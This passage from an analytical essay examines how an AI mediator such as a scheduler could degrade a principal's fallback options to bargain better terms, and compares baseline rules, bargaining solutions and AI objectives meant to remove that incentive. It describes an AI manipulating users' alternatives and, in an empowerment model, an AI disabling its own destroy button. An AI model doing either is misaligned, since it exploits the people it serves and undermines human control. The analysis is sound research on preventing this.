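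The proviso can also be too lenient. Hubin and Lambeth describe a cruel slave owner whose slaves would otherwise belong to somebody crueller. The slaves are better off than they would be without him, so he hasn't worsened their situation in Gauthier's sense. They also describe a father who raises his children to want only to serve him. The children get what they want, so he doesn't violate the proviso either, although he has plainly taken advantage of them.

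### A principal that already depends on the service

In *Getting the Baseline Right*, Viminitz (2016) agrees with Gauthier that it would be irrational to comply with a deal that makes one worse off. But Gauthier measures "worse off" against what would have happened if the parties had never met, while Viminitz measures it against what would happen if they failed to agree.

The two comparisons can differ sharply for someone who already depends on the other party. Suppose B has used the AI scheduler for two years, getting 5 a year from plan Y, and B's fallback has dropped from 4 to 2. The scheduler now proposes plan X, which is worth 2 to B. Without an agreement, B also gets 2, so on Viminitz's comparison plan X doesn't make B worse off. If B had never used the scheduler, B might still have a fallback of 4, so on Gauthier's comparison plan X leaves B worse off by 2.

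How the fallback dropped makes a difference to some of these tests but not others:

| Why B's fallback dropped from 4 to 2 | B's payoff if they fail to agree | B's payoff if they had never met | Is plan X coercive on Zimmerman's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider hired away B's office manager to weaken B | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| The manager lost her skills and the provider did nothing about it | 2 | 4 | Probably not |
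| A rival service closed because customers preferred the scheduler | 2 | 4 | Probably not |
| The manager retired, as she would have done anyway | 2 | 2 | No |

The second row would look more like the missing life jacket if the provider had designed the scheduler to make the manager lose her skills.

"Never having met" also needs a time period. Hubin and Lambeth ask how long an absence Gauthier wants us to imagine. If the scheduler disappeared today, B would get 2, so the comparison protects B only if we imagine the scheduler absent from the beginning. Even then, B got 10 over its two years with plan Y, and a year of plan X would bring the total to 12, the same as three years at 4. If earlier gains can offset later losses, B isn't worse off for having met the scheduler until the fourth year.

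In the third row, a baseline of 4 would not punish the provider for having a better product, because the provider could still keep the full amount by which its service beats the rival's. It would lose only the extra amount it could take from B because the rival has gone. The difficulty is proving that the rival would otherwise have survived.

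## Which baseline rules remove the incentive?

Fairness is one reason to keep B's baseline at 4 after its fallback has dropped to 2. Another is deterrence, because the mediator may have nothing to gain from lowering the fallback if B is still entitled to 4.

### The test

A baseline rule removes the incentive if neither the mediator nor its provider can make b_i lower than it would otherwise be.

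*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) illustrates the idea with a machine that must pursue whatever goal it finds in an envelope. The machine can't affect a goal that somebody wrote an hour ago, but it can write its own if the goal is whatever the envelope contains an hour from now. The paper calls the first kind of goal *uninfluenceable*. The requirement for a baseline is slightly weaker, because it does no harm if the mediator can raise the baseline.

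Setting the baseline equal to the current fallback does not remove the incentive, because cutting B's fallback from 4 to 2 also lowers the baseline and gains the scheduler 0.67.

### Freezing the baseline

The simplest alternative is to record B's fallback on the day B signs up and keep using that number as the baseline. B's baseline then stays at 4, even if someone later lowers the fallback.

Freezing the baseline makes it more profitable to lower B's fallback before B signs, though. A provider that charges a take-it-or-leave-it fee gains 1 a year for each point the baseline drops. If the baseline follows the current fallback, a month-long dip earns the provider one month's gain. If a ten-year contract freezes the baseline at signing, the same dip earns ten years' gain as long as it includes signing day. The provider might, for example, hire away B's office manager just before making its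 offer. A regulator could prevent this by basing the baseline on B's fallback at a date that has already passed, or on its average over several earlier years.

A frozen baseline also goes out of date. If a new rival raises B's fallback to 5, an auditor using the old figure would still approve an outcome worth 4. B can leave if it knows about the rival, so the outdated figure mainly hurts principals who are locked in or badly informed. The figure can also become too generous. If B's office manager retires as she had always planned, B's fallback drops, but the scheduler must still give B an outcome worth 4.

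A related problem appears in research on limiting the side effects of AI systems, where one proposal penalises a system for any difference between the world now and the world when it was switched on. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) reports that this leads to *interference*, in which the system tries to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. Guaranteeing B a payoff of 4 doesn't cause interference, but penalising every drop in B's fallback since signing day would give the scheduler a reason to stop the office manager from taking a better job.

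### The higher of two figures

A rule can account for improvements in a principal's fallback by setting the baseline at the frozen figure or the current fallback, whichever is higher. If B's frozen figure is 4, its baseline stays at 4 when its fallback drops to 2, and becomes 5 when its fallback rises to 5.

But the mediator has a reason to prevent the rise. With a baseline of 5, the scheduler has to choose plan Y every time, and its total drops from 11.33 to 11. It would therefore spend up to 0.33 to keep the new rival out, and a provider charging a fee would spend up to 1. A frozen baseline has the same weakness whenever B is free to leave, because B can then insist on the higher figure whatever the contract says.

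A stricter version would use the highest fallback B has ever had. That protects B's past gains, but it makes every improvement permanent. A rival's one-year discount that raised B's fallback to 5 would lower the scheduler's payoff by 0.33 every year from then on, so the scheduler would have even more reason to block the discount.

### What B would have had without the mediator

Suppose the baseline is what B would be getting now if the mediator had never existed, which is Gauthier's comparison again. The baseline is then still 4 if the mediator drives out B's office manager, and still 5 if it blocks a rival that would have raised B's fallback to 5. The mediator's conduct can't change what would have happened in its absence, so this rule passes the test in principle.

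*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same method to stop an AI system from tampering with its own goals. The system pursues the goals that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, so its actual behaviour can't alter them.

However, somebody has to estimate what B's fallback would have been without the scheduler. The mediator gains as much from persuading an assessor to lower that estimate from 4 to 3 as from lowering the actual fallback by a point, and persuading the assessor may be much easier. The provider would estimate too low and B would estimate too high, so neither should decide alone. An independent assessor could look at similar offices that never used the scheduler, but would probably need the provider's records to tell which offices are similar.

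The mediator's growth can also make the comparison group worse off. Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar each got 3 before an AI marketplace arrived, and once two of them have joined, the third gets 1. An assessor who uses that third firm to estimate what firms would get without the mediator will set the baseline at 1, so the mediator can lower the baseline by signing more firms. The assessor needs evidence from before the mediator arrived or from places it hasn't reached.

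#### What counts as absence?

As with Gauthier's proviso, it matters when the imagined absence begins. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline. A scheduler that stops halfway through a hospital's weekly rota could leave the wards worse off than if they had never used it.

Another possible baseline is what would have happened if the system had skipped only its latest action, which side-effects researchers call the *stepwise inaction* baseline. Suppose the scheduler lowers B's fallback by 0.1 a month for 20 months, from 4 to 2. If it had done nothing in the last month, the fallback would be 2.1, so a participation constraint that used this baseline would protect only 2.1. The baseline works much better in a penalty, because penalizing the scheduler for each 0.1 reduction when it happens eventually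 penalizes it for the full 2 points.

The stepwise version is meant to prevent *offsetting*, in which a system undoes its own good work because it is compared with a system that never acted. In one test environment, a system earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the system had done nothing, so after collecting the reward it puts the vase back on the belt. A mediator has a similar incentive if B's baseline applies to a running total, because it can take back this year what B gained last year. Applying the baseline to each year separately prevents that.

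Some offsetting is welcome, such as retraining an office manager whose skills faded because of the scheduler. But as *Low impact agency* (2023) warns, a system trying to restore the world as it would have been without its actions may ignore the harm the reversal does. For example, B's new employee might lose her job so that the old manager could return.

A mediator can also avoid blame when another would have done the same harm. Suppose two scheduling services arrive together, and either alone would have closed the agency that supplied B's temporary managers. Each can truthfully argue that B's fallback would have dropped to 2 even without it, so the comparison has to remove both at once.

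### Adding back the losses

An assessor could start from B's current fallback and add back only the losses the mediator caused, instead of reconstructing a whole history. If the fallback is 2 and the mediator caused a loss of 2, the baseline is 4.

With perfect information, the add-back rule matches the no-mediator baseline when the mediator has done only harm. They differ if the mediator improved B's fallback, for example by training the office manager until B could get 4.5 alone. The no-mediator baseline would still be 4, while the add-back rule would let B keep 4.5 and so discourage the training.

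In practice the rule protects B only from losses that somebody can trace. If an investigator correctly attributes the loss 60% of the time and leaves the baseline at 2 the other 40%, the scheduler still gains 0.67 in those untraced cases, or 0.27 on average. That is less than half the original incentive, but the scheduler now does best by choosing methods that are hard to trace. Letting the manager's skills fade, for example, would serve it better than something as obvious as hiring her away.

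Making the provider disprove responsibility would close that gap, but providers would then pay for losses they didn't cause. They might also turn away offices whose managers were about to retire.

| Rule for B's baseline | Baseline after the mediator cuts B's fallback from 4 to 2 | Baseline if the mediator blocks a rise from 4 to 5 | How the mediator can still gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current fallback | 2 | 4 | Lower the fallback at any time |
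| Frozen at entry | 4 | 4 | Lower the fallback before entry |
| Higher of frozen and current | 4 | 4 | Block improvements |
| What B would have had without the mediator | 4 | 5 | Bias the estimate |
| Current fallback plus losses the mediator caused | 4 if traced, otherwise 2 | 5 if blocked gains count as losses, otherwise 4 | Hide the cause |

### Bargaining rules that ignore threats

Another approach divides the gains in a way that depends less on fallbacks. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a post by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, starts from a rule that depends more on them, the *CoCo value*, which applies to players who can pay each other. The rule sets their disagreement payoffs to what they would get in a fight where each player maximises its own payoff minus the other's, then splits the gains from avoiding the fight equally.

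Suppose a provider could switch off a user's export tool, which would cut the user's payoff from 4 to 2 and leave the provider's own payoff unchanged. In the imagined fight that sets the baseline, the provider switches the tool off. Avoiding the fight saves 2, which the two split equally, so the provider gets 1 and the user gets 3. The provider gains 1 from being able to do something it otherwise has no reason to do, and it would gain more if it could do the user more harm.

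Diffractor argues that the user shouldn't take this fallback seriously, because the provider wouldn't choose it if talks failed. Diffractor suggests counting only fallbacks in which each side does what is best for itself, given what the other does. But there are usually many such fallbacks and no obvious way to choose among them, and it is unclear how to extend the idea to larger groups.

Diffractor later proposed the *ROSE value*, short for "random-order surplus extraction". Its central requirement is that giving every player buttons that destroy another player's utility should not change anyone's share. The requirement applies when players can press the buttons without losing any utility themselves and can combine them with any other move.

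In the simplest case, one player acts and the other can only pay. The payer then gives the other just enough to make the jointly best action as attractive as the one it would choose for itself. Since the provider above doesn't care about the export tool, it gets 0 and the user keeps 4. If switching the tool off would save the provider 0.5 in running costs, the user pays 0.5 and keeps 3.5. (The CoCo value would give them 1.25 and 2.75.)

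#### Why it has to be 0.5

In this simple case, the requirement about buttons and four other plausible conditions leave only one answer. The argument begins with an artificial game in which the provider has two moves. One gives the provider 0.5 and the user 3.5, and the other gives the provider 0 and the user 4.

1. The provider can guarantee itself 0.5, and the user can't get less than 3.5. No player should accept less than it can guarantee, and the most they can share is 4, so they get exactly 0.5 and 3.5.
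2. Give the provider the buttons. By the central requirement, the shares stay the same.
3. Add the real move of switching off the tool, which gives 0.5 and 2. The provider could already produce that result by choosing the first move and destroying 1.5 of the user's payoff. A duplicate move shouldn't matter, so the shares stay the same.
4. Take away the buttons and the artificial first move. Losing moves shouldn't help the only player who acts, so the provider gets at most 0.5. It can still guarantee 0.5 by switching off the tool.

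What remains is the original game. The provider gets 0.5, and since the players shouldn't waste anything, the user gets 3.5.

#### Threats against people who leave

When both players can act, the ROSE value imagines that each has an equal chance of going first. The first player commits to a move, then pays the second just enough to respond in the way that maximises their total. Let T be the highest total they can reach and S₁ the most that player 1 can extract by going first. S₁ is the largest value, over player 1's moves, of

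(highest total possible after that move) − (most player 2 could then get for itself).

S₂ is the same thing with the players swapped, and player 1 receives

½T + ½(S₁ − S₂).

A button that destroys 2 units of player 2's payoff whatever happens lowers both terms of S₁ by 2, so it has no effect.

But lock-in hurts only the users who leave. Suppose a service has a list price of 8. If a user stays, the user gets 2 and the provider gets 8. If the user leaves, the user gets 4 and the provider gets 0. Then T is 10, the provider can extract 10 − 4 = 6, and the user can extract 4 − 0 = 4. The ROSE value gives the provider 6 and the user 4, so the user effectively gets a discount of 2.

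If the provider now deletes the records of anyone who leaves, the value of leaving falls to 2. The provider can then extract 10 − 2 = 8, while the user can still extract 4. The provider's share rises to 7 and the user's drops to 3, so degrading the fallback by 2 earns the provider 1. A harsher penalty for leaving would earn it nothing more, because the user can always get 2 by staying at the list price. ROSE limits what the provider can gain from such conditional threats but doesn't eliminate the gain, and most ways of degrading a fallback are conditional in this sense, as when a user forgets a skill that matters only if the service is gone.

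ROSE can also disadvantage honest suppliers. When one player acts and the other only pays, a provider that has already built a useful service and can supply it at no further cost receives nothing. To recover its costs, it has to bargain before it builds.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, try to make threats less harmful without making them less effective. If a rival might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business, Bob can tell his AI agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, and Bob loses nothing if it does. In 101 test scenarios, fine-tuning and a procedure that translated one threat into the other before responding were both much better than a simple prompt at making agents treat the two threats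 alike. The translation procedure had the fewest side effects. For B, this approach would help only against degradation that a provider announces as a threat, not against a provider that quietly lets skills fade and then takes advantage of that in bargaining.

### When nobody else knows the fallback

A mediator can't easily tailor its offer to B's fallback if only B knows what it is. In *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, van Damme and Lang (2024) turn this into a theorem about two players who both know that some agreement is better than none, but neither knows how bad disagreement would be for the other. They call a mechanism efficient if its outcome is always Pareto optimal, which here means it never ends in disagreement.

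The theorem applies when players can trade off their payoffs at a constant rate and every combination of possible fallbacks has some chance of being the true one. Under these conditions, if a mechanism is efficient and makes honesty each player's best strategy, no player's expected payoff can depend on its own fallback.

The reason is easiest to see when only B's fallback is uncertain. Suppose the scheduler gave B a lottery worth 4 if B reported a fallback of 4, and plan X if B reported 2. Every report leads to an agreement, so B would risk nothing by always reporting 4, and the scheduler therefore has to treat all reports alike. When the players' fallbacks are correlated, the argument relies on the fixed total, which makes one player's gain the other's loss. Each player can therefore secure a certain amount whatever its fallback, and neither can get more without pushing the other below its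 own secure amount.

The result holds without a constant rate of trade-off if the fallbacks are independent or one player has at most two possible fallbacks. It can fail with three or more players and correlated fallbacks. The result also rules out an efficient mechanism that always gives both players equal gains over their fallbacks, since their payoffs would have to vary with those fallbacks.

A fixed offer must still satisfy a B with the best possible fallback. If that fallback could be as high as 4, the scheduler can choose plan X at most a third of the time, and it gains nothing by secretly cutting this B's fallback to 2. But if the scheduler puts experienced office managers out of work everywhere, everyone will know that B can't have a fallback of 4, and the offer can drop to plan X. Private information therefore gives some protection against degrading one principal's fallback, but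 not against degrading a whole market.

The protection also disappears if the mediator is willing to risk a refusal. Suppose there is a 90% chance that B's fallback is 2 and a 10% chance that it is 4. If the scheduler always proposes plan X, it averages 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 6 = 11.4, slightly more than the 11.33 it gets by avoiding the risk of refusal. van Damme and Lang doubt that such mechanisms would last, because both players would want to renegotiate after a refusal. A scheduler that has run B's calendar for two years may also know B's fallback fairly well.

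### Changing what the AI system is trained to do

If the problem is the AI system rather than its provider, developers could change the system's objective. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes marking part of the world as "delicate" and scoring each action only on effects that don't pass through that part. The score compares each action with a default action.

If B's fallback is treated as delicate, training includes the 0.1 that the scheduler loses this month by cutting out B's office manager, but not the 0.33 it gains next month from the lower fallback. The scheduler then has no reason to lower the fallback on purpose, though it may still do so by accident. The method also doesn't stop a provider from removing an export tool.

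Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go the other way and make human power the thing an AI system tries to increase. They measure a person's power by adding up her chances of reaching each of many possible goals, discounted for delay:

I_h = log₂ Σ C_h(g)^ζ.

Here C_h(g) is person h's discounted chance of reaching goal g. The exponent ζ (suggested value 2) weights reliable options more heavily. Someone who can certainly reach whichever of four goals she chooses has 2 bits of power.

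The objective then combines everyone's power in a way that protects the weakest most. At one setting of its inequality parameter (ξ = 2), no increase for three others who started with one bit each can justify taking a person's last bit of power. This protects B much more than a total-maximising scheduler does, but it doesn't guarantee protection for each principal, because B can still lose if enough other people gain.

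The measure also counts what people can do *with the AI's help*. If B can reach the same four goals through the scheduler whether or not its office manager stays in practice, B has 2 bits either way, and the system has no reason to preserve her skills. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it may break down or become corrupted. The system would then have a reason to preserve B's ability to manage alone.

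A system trained to empower people could also become harder to switch off as they come to rely on it. In one of the paper's models, the AI system can disable a pause button and a button that destroys it. In most settings it disables the destroy button, because destroying the system would permanently deprive people of its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless people are likely to press it often or depend heavily on the system. When people had 100 bits of power with the system and 90 without it, it left the pause button on only if the chance of a press at each opportunity was below about 1 in 11. By the paper's approximation, doubling the gap to 20 bits lowers that limit to about 1 in 20.

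These are mathematical results about small models, and Heitzig and Potham leave tests of the approach to a companion paper. They also warn that such a system might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them reach their goals.

### What protection costs

A guaranteed baseline can make principals careless. Suppose B spends 0.3 a year to keep its office manager in practice. Under the current-fallback rule, if B stopped doing this, it could eventually lose 2 a year through worse terms from the scheduler. With a baseline frozen at 4, B would lose nothing as long as the scheduler works and its provider keeps the promise, so B may stop paying. Contract law often denies compensation for losses that the victim could reasonably have avoided. A baseline rule could do the same, but an assessor would then have to determine how much of the decline in B's fallback came from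 B's neglect and how much from the mediator's actions.

Generous baselines may also be impossible to meet together. Suppose A's baseline was frozen at 8 while A had an excellent assistant, who has since retired, and B's was frozen at 4. The scheduler must choose plan X at least half the time to give A at least 8, but no more than a third of the time to give B at least 4. If it has to shut down because it can't do both, A gets 2 and B gets 4. Choosing X a third of the time would have given A 7.33 and B the same 4.

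The current-fallback rule never has this problem, because if no plan suits everyone, walking away gives each principal exactly its baseline. Side payments can sometimes make a higher baseline achievable. Here, plan X with a payment of 2 from A to B would do so. Heitzig and Potham note that a constraint that human power must never fall may likewise be impossible to satisfy.

#### Manipulating the choice of rule

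A company may also be able to influence which rule the regulator picks. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes a "Poisoned Apple" effect, in which a new AI model changes a market's rules even though no one uses the model.

In the paper's main example, Alice and Bob choose language models to bargain for them, and a regulator chooses the bargaining rules that produce the fairest result. At first Alice gets 0.49, Bob gets 0.50 and the fairness score is 1.00. Alice then releases a new model. Under the existing rules she would use it, and fairness would drop to 0.976. The regulator switches to rules that raise fairness to 0.990, and under those rules neither side wants the new model. Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob gets 0.46.

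The researchers looked for this effect in data from 80,100 simulated bargaining, trade and persuasion games between 13 language models. They made more than 50,000 comparisons, each adding one model to those already available. Adding a model often helped one side and hurt the other. In some settings, up to about three in ten of these cases involved a change of rules and a new model that nobody used.

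Letting the regulator ban one model made the problem worse. In bargaining with a fairness goal, it raised the share from 25.0% to 40.6%. The regulator's best response was sometimes to ban a different model and also change the rules, which gave a release more ways to shift the outcome. The effect eventually declined as the regulator was allowed to ban more models.

These results are calculated from simulated games, and the model doesn't include a company deciding whether a release is worthwhile. They suggest a risk for a regulator that reviews its baseline rule after every new product. A provider could announce a tool that would be harmful under a frozen baseline, push the regulator towards a rule that suits the provider better, and never sell the tool. Committing to one rule in advance would prevent this, but it could leave the regulator with an inferior rule, because after 43% to 53% of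 releases the rules that had been best before were no longer the best.

### Keeping the promise

Even with a perfect baseline, principals have only a promise that the deal will match it. *A Stochastic Growth Model for Online Platforms* (2026) separates two promises that a platform might make to the people who supply its services. A *static* participation constraint requires the deal to be good enough when they join, while a *dynamic* one requires it to stay good enough that they never want to quit. For example, if the outside option pays 4 a year, a two-year contract that pays 7 and then 1 meets the static constraint because both total 8. It fails the dynamic constraint because anyone who takes it will want to leave after the first year.

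B may have no reason to quit when the mediator breaks its promise. If B's contract guarantees 4 but leaving would give it only 2, the provider can cut B's payoff to 2 and B will stay. Being free to leave secures B only 2, whatever baseline the contract sets. Without other enforcement, a frozen baseline therefore works like the current-fallback rule, and the provider has the same reason to degrade B's alternatives.

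Partial enforcement restores part of the protection. If a court makes the provider honour the baseline half the time, B can expect 3 on average, so a provider that cuts the fallback from 4 to 2 still gains 1. Damages equal to B's loss don't remove that gain, because the provider would have to pay at least 4, twice the shortfall, whenever it loses in court.

Outside enforcement also has to work for a party in a weak position. B may need records that only the provider holds, and has to manage on 2 while the case continues. An independent assessor with access to those records would help B prove its case. To support B in the meantime, the provider could deposit money with a third party, which would pay B as soon as the assessor found a shortfall. A regulator could also order the provider to restore the old terms during the dispute, as the European Commission did for rival chatbots on WhatsApp.

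Another option is to protect the fallback itself. If B's office manager does the scheduling one week in ten, and B keeps a usable copy of its records, its fallback may stay close to 4. The provider then can't push B far below 4 without losing B as a customer, and B doesn't need a court. This costs 0.3 a year, so it is worthwhile for B if it would otherwise face more than a 15% chance of losing 2. B may be tempted to skip the expense if its baseline is guaranteed, so the contract could make the provider pay for it. Regular weeks without the scheduler would also show how well B manages alone, giving an assessor better evidence than either side's estimate.

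Practice can't preserve an alternative that depends on other people. However skilled Ash's traders are at dealing by phone, Ash would still need an enforceable baseline or a prior agreement with Birch and Cedar.
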